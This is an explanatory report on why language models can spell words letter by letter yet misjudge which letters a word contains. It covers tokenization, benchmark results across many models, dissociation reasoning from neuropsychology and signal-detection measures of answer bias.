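# Why language models can spell a word and still misjudge which letters it contains

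## What is the gap, and what does a language model receive when it reads a word?

When a user asks Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model made by Meta, to spell "hello", it writes H-E-L-L-O. But when the user asks whether the letter "a" is in "hello", it answers yes.

*Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports this exchange and similar wrong answers from three more models. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Users noticed early that these programs write fluently but make mistakes about the letters in ordinary words. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024) mentions a case in which ChatGPT could not tell whether "blueberry" contains an "r". In the most famous example, even the largest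 models used to say that "strawberry" has two r's.

Newer models do better. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on 400 yes-or-no questions about letters in English words. Half the answers were yes, so guessing would score about 50%. The models saw four worked examples and wrote no reasoning before their answers. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models got 77.5% right with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), 93.5% with 9 billion and 98.5% with 27 billion. Counting letters remains less reliable. In November 2025, Rabe, Clymo and Dong could still make Google's Gemini miscount by misspelling "strawberry" with an extra r and adding a stray parenthesis (*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, 2026).

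It is odd that a language model can write out a word's letters in order without error and still misjudge which letters the word contains. The explanation starts with what the model receives when it reads the word.

### From text to one next token

A language model normally receives a word without its letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters of English per token. The numbers are arbitrary labels that don't show which letters a token contains. "Hello world" becomes 15496 and 995 in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, according to *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025). It becomes 9906 and 1917 in the tokenizer of the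 later GPT-4, as *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) shows.

The model then uses each number to look up a row in a table. That row is a list of numbers called the token's embedding. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows, one per token. Training adjusts the rows along with the rest of the model. Nobody writes a token's spelling into its row, so anything the model learns about a token's letters comes from its training text.

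From here the computation runs through a stack of layers. Call the token numbers $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and the embedding table $E$. The model starts with one list of numbers per position and recomputes it layer by layer:

$$h_i^{0} = E[t_i], \qquad h_i^{\ell} = F_\ell\left(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_i^{\ell-1}\right)$$

The list $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Each $F_\ell$ can draw on the current position and on earlier ones, never on later ones. After the last layer, $N$, the model takes the hidden state at the final position and gives every token $v$ in the vocabulary a score, which a standard formula (the softmax) turns into a probability:

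$$P(v) = \frac{e^{u_v \cdot h_n^{N}}}{\sum_{v'} e^{u_{v'} \cdot h_n^{N}}}$$

Here $u_v$ is another learned list of numbers, with a separate list for each token $v$. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one next token. The software appends that token to the text and starts the next pass.

If a model answers a question about letters immediately, it has to do all the necessary computation in a single forward pass. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* by giving models an unfinished sentence such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and taking the most probable next token as the answer. By contrast, a model that spells a word runs a new forward pass for each token, and its input includes the letters it has already written.

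### How frequent letter pairs become tokens

Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method from 1994 that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). The procedure starts by splitting every word into single characters and adding an end-of-word mark. It then counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and repeats. The designer has to choose only one setting, the number of merges.

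The sample program that Sennrich and colleagues printed works on a toy text in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pair e-s occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". No pair is more common, so "es" becomes the first new symbol. The program then joins "es" with t to make "est", and joins "est" with the end-of-word mark. The next two merges make "lo" and "low", which each occur seven times, and three more make "ne", "new" and "newest". After these eight merges, "newest" is a single symbol, while "widest", which is half as common, is still split into w, i, d and "est".

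Only a word's frequency determines how far its letters are merged into one symbol. More common words are merged more completely, which is why a model can have trouble with questions about the letters in ordinary words.

Unlike the toy, working tokenizers usually start from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, so they can handle any script. They also cut the text into chunks by a fixed rule before merging begins, and *TokEval* (2026) points out that no token can be longer than a chunk. In OpenAI's tokenizers, a chunk often includes the space in front of a word, so " world" with a leading space has its own token.

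Language models receive tokens instead of individual letters because tokens are more efficient to process, even though they obscure spelling. Feeding in raw bytes would preserve the letters, but it would make every text several times longer, and the computation needed to relate positions to one another grows steeply with length.

### One word in several forms

A tokenizer doesn't even lose the letters in the same way each time. Rabe and colleagues list how GPT-4's tokenizer splits sixteen variants of "strawberry", among them these:

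| Text | Tokens | Where the r's are |
|---|---|---|
| "strawberry" with nothing before it | str, aw, berry | one in "str", two in "berry" |
| " strawberry" with a leading space | the whole word as one token | all three in one token |
| "Strawberry" with nothing before it | Str, aw, berry | one in "Str", two in "berry" |
| "STRAWBERRY" | ST, RAW, B, ERRY | one in "RAW", two in "ERRY" |
| "'STRAWBERRY" after an apostrophe | 'S, TR, AW, B, ERRY | one in "TR", two in "ERRY" |

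According to *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), a model receives "strawberry" without a leading space as three tokens: "str" (496), "aw" (675) and "berry" (15717). With a leading space, the whole word is one token with a different number. Words in a sentence mostly follow a space, so the question "How many r's are in strawberry?" gives the model that single token, with no separate "berry" in which to find two r's.

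All these forms start as unrelated rows in the embedding table. A model has to learn from text that they stand for the same word, and it has to learn how each is spelled. Rabe and colleagues count 22 distinct tokens across their variants of "strawberry", and "apple" has eleven entries in GPT-4's vocabulary, counting versions that differ in capitalization or in what precedes the word. Other companies' tokenizers behave similarly but differ in the details. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) reports that Meta's LLaMA-3 keeps "running" whole and splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING", whereas Google's Gemma-2 has a single token for each.

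Models do receive single letters as tokens, in initials, in lists, and in any word that someone has spelled out. But a commenter under the forum post *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* points out that a model can handle the token "e" well and still lack the information that "strawberry" contains exactly one e.

### Four tasks on the same letters

Studies of this subject use several tasks that are easy to confuse. Let $w$ be a word with $L$ letters, $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_L$, and let $c$ be a letter.

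In the spelling task, a model must write the letters $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_L$ in order, with a separator between each letter and the next. Without separators, it could repeat the word "additional" by copying one token, which would not show whether it knows the letters. The prompt in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) therefore requires spaces between the letters, so that the model cannot answer by copying the whole token.

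A letter-presence question asks whether $c$ occurs in $w$. The right answer is yes if $w_i = c$ for at least one $i$, and no otherwise. Larni and colleagues use this definition and ignore case.

A letter-counting question asks how often $c$ occurs:

$$N(w, c) = \left|\{\, i : w_i = c \,\}\right|$$

The count $N(w,c)$ is 4 for the word "mississippi" and the letter "s", an example from *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025). A letter is present when $N(w,c) > 0$, so a model with a reliable count could answer the yes-or-no question from that count alone.

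Letter-position questions either give a position and ask for the letter, as in "What is the third letter of the word 'banana'?", or give a letter and ask for the position of its first or last occurrence. Uzan and Pinter separate these from counting questions because they require different information. A model might have accurate information about which letters a word contains but not about where they are. Their questions number positions from 0, as programmers do, so the last "n" in "cinnamon" is at position 7, not 8. A model that gets this convention wrong will appear to have misjudged the spelling.

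The spelling of "strawberry" is s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y. From that list you can tell that the word has no z and has three r's, in places 3, 8 and 9, counting from 1. The list contains the answer to every question of the other three types. However, someone who had correct yes-or-no answers for all 26 letters would know that the word contains a, b, e, r, s, t, w and y, but not their order or how often each occurs. Spelling therefore requires more information than a letter-presence question does, yet the models are good at spelling.

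Tokenization, the usual explanation, cannot alone explain why a model can spell a word but misjudge which letters it contains, because tokens hide the letters equally in both tasks. In their guide, Karpathy and Turgutlu attribute language models' inability to spell words to tokenization.

Being able to spell a word is consistent with misjudging which letters it contains, because having information differs from being able to use it on demand. Most people can recite the alphabet easily but need a moment to say which letter comes two before q.

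### Three places where the answer could go wrong

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a dissociation, which a McGraw-Hill glossary defines as a patient having an impairment in one function and none in another. Some people with severe amnesia, for instance, learn new skills at a normal rate but forget the lessons. Here the word means success on one task and failure on another that seems to draw on the same knowledge. The comparison with patients is imperfect because the model has suffered no injury, and whether a pair of scores shows a dissociation depends on how fair the two tests were.

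Supposing that the dissociation is real, the fault could lie at several points between the embedding and the answer.

The hidden states may not contain the letters. The model would then need another way to spell, possibly a chain of learned habits in which the token for "hello" triggers an h, the token and the h together trigger an e, and so on. The letters would exist only while the chain was running, and a question that requires an immediate yes or no would never start it. If so, researchers should find little when they train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property, such as a letter count, from a model's hidden states.

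Another possibility is that the hidden states at the word's position hold its letters, but the layers fail to bring that information to the final position, where the model computes its next token. Xiong and colleagues favour this explanation. They think models encode what a word consists of but don't use that information when a question calls for it. If so, a probe should be able to recover the letters at the word's position but not at the final one.

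Datta and colleagues report that, at least for counting, the correct answer can already be read from the early and middle layers, but a few components near the end of the model lower its probability in favour of a wrong one. On this account, the letter information reaches the model and later layers override it. Probes should then succeed at almost every layer, and the correct answer should become less likely only towards the last layers.

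Probes alone will have trouble deciding between these accounts. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Character Information in Language Models* that a word's last letter is a fixed property of the word, so a probe that finds it at the answer position may be reading information stored with the word, information the model assembled in response to the question, or a mixture. A successful probe is therefore far from proof that the model had the answer ready and failed to give it. Different accounts may also be true in different cases. A model could carry a word's first letter all the way to the output, lose its fifth on the way, and have no count of its r's.

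## How well do models spell, and how badly do they answer questions about the same letters?

Xiong and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model that Google released in 2024, to spell 814 English words that are each a single token. It spelled 97.4% of them correctly. But when they asked it whether a given letter occurs in a word, it often answered yes about letters that weren't there. For some letters, they reported more than ten times as many wrong yes answers as correct ones, though this ratio can be inflated when a letter is rare.

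Xiong and colleagues compared the model's estimate of how many different letters each word contains with the actual number (four in "hello", where the l occurs twice). The estimates were less accurate for longer words.

When asked whether "hello" contains an "a", Llama 3.1 8B answered yes and then went through the word to justify its answer. It correctly stated for each of the five letters that the letter was not an "a", but then concluded that "a" was the fifth letter. The model answered before checking any letters, so the check could not have informed its initial answer, but it could still have corrected itself at the end.

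### Spelling is close to perfect

The highest spelling scores come from *Embers of Autoregression*. The researchers randomly chose 1,000 lowercase words from a large collection of internet text. Each word was a single token both with and without a space in front, so a model could not read any of the letters off its input. GPT-4 spelled 999 of them correctly. Its one mistake was spelling "backend" as b-e-c-k-e-n-d.

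GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scored 98.1% under strict marking, or 99.8% if answers with hyphens between the letters instead of the requested spaces count as correct. Such answers made up 17 of its 19 errors. The researchers accepted them, reasoning that a model that writes i-n-d-u-s-t-r-y can spell the word even though it didn't follow the instruction. Other studies mark such answers as wrong, so a spelling score a few points below 100% doesn't necessarily mean that a model got any letters wrong.

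### Spelling and letter presence in the same model

*LMentry* (Efrat, Honovich and Levy, 2022) was an early collection of tests of this kind. Some of its tasks ask a model to write a word that contains a given letter, or to give the first or last letter of a word. *Multi-LMentry* (Moroni, Aula-Blasco and colleagues) describes LMentry's tasks as trivial for people but surprisingly difficult for language models. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) points out that these letter tasks are not very good tests of whether a model knows a word's letters. A model can produce a word containing "b" by picking one that starts with "b", and it probably gets extra practice with first letters from acronyms and alliteration.

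Most of the tasks in CUTE require a model to know every letter of a word. Edman, Schmid and Fraser tested freely available models with 7 to 132 billion parameters on the 1,000 most frequent English words of at least three letters, with four worked examples in each prompt. The models spelled very well but did badly when asked whether a word contained a certain letter. The researchers had expected a model that could spell a word to be able to answer that question.

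To check whether the models had misunderstood the question about letters, the researchers asked them whether a given word occurs in a given sentence. The models did well, so they could handle a question of the form "is there an X in Y?" when X was a word.

In *EXECUTE* (2025), the same three researchers, Edman, Schmid and Fraser, extended the test to eight languages. They took the English words from simple stories that GPT-4 had written. For each yes-or-no task, they gave two examples with the answer yes and two with the answer no, since a model might otherwise copy the more common answer. These are the English results for eight of their eleven models, in per cent. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

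| Model | Spells the word | Says whether a letter is in a word | Says whether a word is in a sentence | Inserts a letter into a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 96.7 | 62.6 | 94.3 | 11.8 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 98.5 | 73.1 | 99.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.3 | 68.0 | 99.7 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.5 | 69.5 | 99.7 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7 | 65.1 | 97.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.5 | 80.3 | 100.0 | 10.9 |
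| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.7 | 81.9 | 98.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 98.6 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 15.9 |
| Guessing | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The letter-presence scores are worse than they look, because a coin toss would get half the questions right. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy $a$ is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1$$

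For Gemma 2 9B this gives $k = 0.36$. The model can spell 99% of words, but it scores as if it knew the answers to only about a third of the questions about their letters and guessed the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, $k$ is 0.30. Real models don't divide questions so neatly into known and guessed, but the calculation gives a fairer idea of the gap than the raw percentages do.

Qwen 2.5 32B is the exception, with $k$ at about 0.90. Qwen 2.5 7B is the worst speller in the table, yet it does better on letter presence than Llama 3.1 70B, which is ten times its size and spells almost perfectly. Size helps the Llama models a good deal but hardly helps the Gemma models. Edman, Schmid and Fraser don't explain why the Qwen models are ahead. Spelling accuracy doesn't predict how well a model will answer questions about letters, at least among models that all spell this well.

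The result doesn't seem to depend much on the word list either. On the original CUTE test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.8% on spelling and 67.1% on letter presence, close to its scores in the table.

### Editing words, and spelling in other scripts

In the insertion task, a model has to add a letter after every occurrence of another one, so adding "b" after every "e" in "there" gives "thebreb". No model in the table did this correctly more than 16% of the time. Most did far better with whole words. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, inserted a word into a sentence correctly 94.9% of the time. Even Qwen 2.5 32B, which was almost always right about whether a word contained a given letter, scored only 15.9% when inserting letters and 11.5% when swapping two letters.

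These failures are weaker evidence about letters than the yes-or-no questions are. The right answer is usually a non-word such as "thebreb", and Edman, Schmid and Fraser observe that language models are biased towards writing real words. A model might therefore find the right letters and still "correct" the result into something more familiar. Xiong and colleagues saw this happen when they asked a model to remove the "n" from "include" and it returned "include" unchanged. Deleting letters is easier, perhaps because the model only has to leave something out. Gemma 2 9B did it correctly for 58.5% of the English words in *EXECUTE*. Yes-or-no questions avoid the bias towards real words because neither answer requires the model to write a non-word.

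Outside English, *EXECUTE* reports some cases where models answered questions about letters better than they spelled. Qwen 2.5 32B spelled 14.3% of Amharic words correctly but correctly answered 93.5% of the letter-presence questions about them. In Hindi, it scored 57.7% on spelling and 98.3% on letter presence. In Russian, Llama 3.1 70B spelled better than it answered, as is typical in English, scoring 97.6% on spelling and 60.2% on letter presence.

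Part of the explanation may be that tokenizers break most Amharic characters into several tokens each. A model can then look for the same short run of tokens in the word, much as it would look for a word in a sentence. This doesn't explain why the spelling went so badly, and the Amharic failures could have as much to do with the required format as with the letters. Still, they are evidence against the view that spelling is simply the easier task, since a model that could answer the questions should then always be able to spell.

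### The same questions put to people

In *Large Language Models Lack Understanding of Character Composition of Words*, Shin and Kaneko (2024) tested whether the questions are harder than they seem by giving people the same prompts as four models: GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral 7B. Each task had 100 prompts, with text from Wikipedia.

In one task, participants had to find all the words in a text that contain a certain letter, which amounts to a letter-presence question about every word. Shin and Kaneko report precision, the share of listed words that contain the letter, and recall, the share of words containing the letter that were listed. Other tasks asked for an anagram, or for the number of times a letter or a type of letter, such as a vowel, occurs. The scores below are percentages.

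| | Finding words with a letter: precision | Finding words with a letter: recall | Counting letters | Making anagrams | Counting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 98.9 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 52.3 | 69.1 | 59 | 91 | 98 |
| Claude | 40.6 | 53.4 | 51 | 93 | 93 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.9 | 60.2 | 63 | 92 | 97 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.4 | 67.1 | 60 | 88 | 91 |

People made almost no mistakes, and when they missed a word, the letter was usually in the middle of it. The models both missed words and listed words without the letter, which made up nearly half of GPT-4's lists. For "People enjoy music", for instance, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini all listed "music" among the words containing an "o". Only Mistral answered correctly.

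The anagram scores are surprising. A correct answer had to contain the same letters as the original word, each the same number of times, but it did not have to be a real word. GPT-4 did this in 91% of cases but counted letters correctly in only 59%. As with spelling, the models were much better at writing out a word's letters than at answering a question about them.

Shin and Kaneko suspect that the models had seen many anagrams during training. All four models did worse on longer and unfamiliar words, which fits that suspicion. If Shin and Kaneko are right, the anagram scores reflect memory for common words more than a general ability to handle letters, and some spelling scores might too.

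Shin and Kaneko didn't ask the models to spell, so their results alone don't show the whole gap between spelling and answering questions about letters. GPT-4's near-perfect spelling comes from a different experiment with different words, and possibly a different version of the model. Searching a text for every word with an "o" also takes more steps than answering one question about one word. Some of the models' trouble had nothing to do with letters. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini all failed when told to remove the third word of a sentence. Tokenization preserves the boundaries between words, so these three models evidently had trouble with positions of any kind.

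### Counting, from "strawberry" to 7,790 words

The famous strawberry question tests only one word, so it can't show how often models miscount letters. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, to count the r's in 7,790 English words. They picked the words at random from a public list, with equal numbers of short and long ones. GPT-4o got 1,188 wrong, or 15.25%. On the same words, it miscounted the a's 12.98% of the time and the m's 11.77%.

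That is much better than the 59% that GPT-4 scored for Shin and Kaneko, but the tests differed, so the gap isn't evidence of progress. Shin and Kaneko's prompts could ask for all the vowels in a word, while many English words contain no "r", and "none" may well be an easy answer. Conde and colleagues don't break down the errors by the true number of r's, so we can't tell how GPT-4o did on words with two or three. Much smaller models do far worse. Datta and colleagues made Llama, Qwen and Gemma models answer in a single forward pass, and the models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing.

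A model can also miscount for a reason unrelated to letters. In an example from *Embers of Autoregression*, GPT-4 counted the letters in two strings, one with 30 letters and one with 29, and answered 30 both times. The paper attributes this to 30 appearing much more often in text than 29, and to language models' tendency to give likely answers even when a question has only one correct answer. Ordinary words have far fewer letters, but the same tendency could affect small numbers. Asking whether a word contains a letter avoids this problem, although a model might still be biased towards answering yes.

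Rabe and colleagues report that by late 2025 the most advanced models answered the original strawberry question correctly when asked directly, but that small changes to the question could still cause errors. Besides Gemini's miscount of the misspelled "strawberry", they collected wrong answers from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5. One of their questions was how many r's were in a made-up word.

Rabe and colleagues write that such failures weren't hard to find and that their examples are a selection from just a few attempts. These examples show that the models could still fail, but not how often. In January 2026 they added screenshots that they take as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question itself. If so, a correct answer about "strawberry" may just be memorized, and an invented word is a better test.

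### Models of 2026, with written reasoning off and on

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and in some of them the user can turn this on or off. Larni and colleagues tested two such models in both modes: Qwen3.6-27B from Alibaba and Gemma4-31B from Google. The words came from a list of more than 236,000 entries, including very rare ones such as "osphresiology". The tasks included saying whether a word contains a given letter, how long it is, and whether it is a palindrome. The scores are percentages for English words, with four worked examples in each prompt.

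| Question | Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | Gemma4-31B, reasoning off | Gemma4-31B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this letter in the word? | 96.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| How many letters does the word have? | 96.5 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| Is the word a palindrome? | 94.2 | 88.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 |

On letter presence, both models are nearly perfect even when they have to answer without reasoning first. With reasoning on, Qwen3.6-27B made 8 errors in 400 questions instead of 13, a difference small enough to be chance. Reasoning made no difference for Gemma4-31B. Three other models that Larni and colleagues tested with reasoning did about as well: DeepSeek-R1-32B got 98.8%, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B 99.5% and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade-2 100%.

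This is a large change from two years earlier, when Gemma 2 27B, which is nearly as big as Gemma4-31B, scored only 69.5% in *EXECUTE*. The two tests used different words and prompts, but a list with so many rare words is unlikely to have made the questions that much easier. Smaller models can still have the weakness, as the much lower score of the smallest Qwen3.5 model shows.

It is harder to say how far these results extend. Larni and colleagues didn't test spelling, so their results can't show how the gap between spelling a word and judging which letters it contains has changed within a model. They tested only models that anyone can download, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so their scores don't cover the much larger models behind the best-known chatbots. The newest evidence in this report on those larger models is Rabe and colleagues' handful of examples from November 2025.

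Reasoning does not always help models recognize palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B scored about six points lower with reasoning on. Across random strings and English words, it correctly rejected every non-palindrome but recognized only 77% of the real palindromes, compared with 91% with reasoning off. But when Larni and colleagues left the worked examples out of the prompt, reasoning raised the model's palindrome score from 91.9% to 95.5%.

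None of these models can yet reliably locate character positions in a long text. Larni and colleagues gave them documents of 200 to 500 words and asked for the exact text between two character positions, which requires keeping count over thousands of characters. GPT-OSS-20B did best, scoring 6.75% when given four examples. Gemma4-31B scored 0.5%, and Qwen3.6-27B got none right, with or without reasoning.

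## How can one tell a real dissociation from a flawed test?

Gemma 2 9B spelled 99.3% of the English words in *EXECUTE* but got only 68.0% of the letter-presence questions right. Before concluding that the model knew the letters and failed to use them, one has to rule out several other explanations. The questions might be harder than the spelling. The model might tend to say yes whatever the word is, or it might misunderstand the question. If the two tasks use different words, it might not know how to spell the words in the questions. Good scores can mislead too, since a model can guess correctly or repeat a memorized answer.

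### What a second patient adds

Psychologists who study brain injuries have long had to deal with tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose that damage to the temporal lobes leaves someone bad at telling things apart by sight but still good at doing so by touch, a pattern called a single dissociation. In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued that this doesn't show that the temporal lobes serve vision and not touch, because both abilities might depend on the same region, with vision more easily disturbed (as recounted in *Double Dissociation*, Davies, 2010).

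*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) makes the same point with walking and running. Many people can walk normally but hardly run at all. Running uses the same parts of the body but demands more of them. *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991) lists such differences in demand among the artefacts that can mislead researchers.

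Teuber's remedy was to look for a double dissociation, in which one patient does well on task I and badly on task II, while a second patient shows the opposite pattern.

Davies gives an example from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, a patient known as HM could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the theory of the time, in which new memories pass through a short-term store on their way to the long-term one. On that theory, long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs plus something else, which HM had lost. But another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits and yet learned new material normally. When Shallice first heard about KF, he replied that such a case was theoretically impossible. Psychologists came to favour theories with a second route into long-term memory.

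Xiong and colleagues report that Gemma 2 9B spells words well but answers questions about their letters badly, which resembles HM's case. The equivalent of KF would be a model that can reliably say whether a letter is in a word but can't write out the word's letters.

### Is there a double dissociation for letters?

Two of the *EXECUTE* results look like a real dissociation. Llama 3.1 70B spelled Russian words well but did badly at judging whether a letter was present, while Qwen 2.5 32B did the reverse in Hindi, so each model did better than the other on one of the tasks.

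Such a crossover matters because no single ability can explain it, as long as having more of that ability never hurts. Let $r$ be the amount of the ability that a model has, and let its spelling score $f(r)$ and its letter-presence score $g(r)$ never fall as $r$ rises. Then for any two models A and B:

$$f(r_A) > f(r_B) \;\Rightarrow\; r_A > r_B \;\Rightarrow\; g(r_A) \ge g(r_B)$$

If spelling and judging letter presence depend on the same ability, and model A spells better than model B, A must do at least as well on letter presence. Finding that each model has a different best task isn't enough to show a dissociation. If A scored 90% on spelling and 80% on letter presence, and B scored 30% and 50%, B might just have less of the same ability.

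In English, Gemma 2 27B spelled better than Qwen 2.5 7B but did worse on letter presence. But the spelling gap was only about five points, and strict marking of hyphens and spaces could account for it.

The larger crossover between Russian and Hindi isn't a clean double dissociation either. Neuropsychologists assume that all healthy people share the same mental architecture, so differences between two patients come from their injuries. Llama and Qwen never shared an architecture in this sense, because different companies built them with different tokenizers and training texts. The languages differ as well. Schmidt and Biafora add in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (2023) that comparing two measures makes sense only if both depend on the same feature of the stimulus. A letter question may fail this condition in Amharic, where a model can answer by looking for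 a run of tokens without being able to spell anything.

Better evidence would come from testing both tasks on the same model, language and list of words. Researchers could switch off different parts of the model and look for one change that harms only its spelling and another that harms only its answers about letters. Finding both would still not prove that the two tasks use separate machinery. Dunn and Kirsner (1988) point out in *Discovering functionally independent mental processes* that a single process can produce what looks like a double dissociation. This could happen if more of that process helped one task and hurt the other. In *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory*, a memory model without separate verbal and spatial modules reproduced a double dissociation that psychologists had taken as evidence for such modules. Davies concludes that a double dissociation supports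 the best available explanation without ruling out all others.

Showing that a model has knowledge it doesn't use takes less evidence than this. If a model spells "hello" correctly and then says it contains an "a", it may well have failed because the second question is harder, but its correct spelling still shows that it can produce the letters.

An exact spelling shows whether any given letter is in the word, so any extra difficulty in answering that question must come from something else, perhaps from having to answer within a single forward pass. Even an inexact spelling gives the right answer for most letters. GPT-4 spelled "backend" as b-e-c-k-e-n-d, which gives the right answer for every letter of the alphabet except "a".

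### When a model likes to say yes

A model that answers yes too readily will often be wrong about absent letters, even if it has good information about the word. Signal detection theory separates this bias from a lack of information. It assumes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence that the letter is present, and that the model answers yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is how well the evidence separates words with the letter from words without it, and bias is where the threshold lies.

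The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate $H$ is the share of words with the letter for which the model says yes, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of words without it for which the model says yes. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5)$ is 0. A $d'$ of 0 means the model doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of word. A negative $c$ means it is biased towards answering yes.

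These measures help with the most striking number in Xiong and colleagues, which the text and figure caption describe differently. In the text, false positive rates for certain letters are "up to 1050% higher than true positives", which would make them up to 11.5 times as high. The caption defines the percentages as the ratio of false to true positives, which would make the maximum 10.5 times.

It also matters whether the 10.5-to-1 ratio of false alarms to hits compares rates or counts. If the false-alarm rate were 10.5 times the hit rate, the hit rate could be no higher than 9.5%, and the model would say yes far more often when the letter was absent. A preference for yes can't cause that. As Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, bias moves the threshold for all items alike, so sensitivity below chance means that the evidence for the letter tends to be stronger when the letter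 is absent. A ratio of counts could be that high because most words don't contain the letter, which leaves more chances for false alarms than for hits.

Take an invented model that says yes to 95% of words with a certain letter and to 20% of words without it. Here is how it would do on two lists of 1,000 words:

| | Letter in 20 words | Letter in 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct yes answers | 19 | 475 |
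| Wrong yes answers | 196 | 100 |
| Wrong yes answers as a percentage of correct ones | 1,032% | 21% |
| All answers correct | 80.3% | 87.5% |
| $d'$ | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| $c$ | −0.40 | −0.40 |

The model behaves in exactly the same way on both lists, but the ratio is about fifty times higher on the first. Sensitivity and bias don't change, because they depend only on the two rates:

$$d' = 1.645 - (-0.842) \approx 2.49, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.645 - 0.842) \approx -0.40$$

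This model leans towards yes but has good information about the letters. If its threshold for answering yes were midway, it would get about 89% of the questions right on a balanced list, not much more than the 87.5% it gets now. A model can therefore have a ratio of about 1,000% and still usually be right. Gemma 2 9B's score of 68.0% in *EXECUTE* suggests that it is not such a model.

Plain accuracy can also hide what a model knows. These three invented models all score 68% on a balanced test:

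| Yes when present | Yes when absent | $d'$ | $c$ | Score with no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 32% | 0.94 | 0 | 68% |
| 95% | 59% | 1.42 | −0.94 | 76% |
| 99.9% | 63.9% | 2.73 | −1.72 | 91% |

Moving the threshold would not help the model in the top row but would fix most of the errors of the model in the bottom row. A study should therefore report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, the number of words each is based on, and $d'$ and $c$. Balanced accuracy is a good choice for a single overall score. It averages accuracy on words with the letter and accuracy on words without it, so it doesn't depend on how common the letter is.

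A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes $d'$ infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of questions for each kind of word. The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for both kinds. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three models on factual questions and found unequal variation in all 42 conditions. Researchers who can see a model's probabilities can avoid this assumption by calculating how often a word with the letter gets a higher probability of "yes" than a word without it.

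Cacioli also tested temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Raising it moved the threshold, as expected, but also increased measured sensitivity, even as the answers became less accurate. Temperature should therefore stay the same throughout a comparison.

### When the question itself gets in the way

A model can also fail because of how a question tests its knowledge. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared two ways of testing knowledge of English. In one, the researchers gave a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and checked whether "are" was a more probable next word than "is". In the other, they asked the model which word was most likely to come next. Across six models and four experiments, reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. Hu and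 Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about language is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

Spelling is closer to the direct method, because after "h-e-l-l-" a model only has to continue the text, as it did in training. To answer "Is there an 'a' in 'hello'?", the model has to make a judgement about the word.

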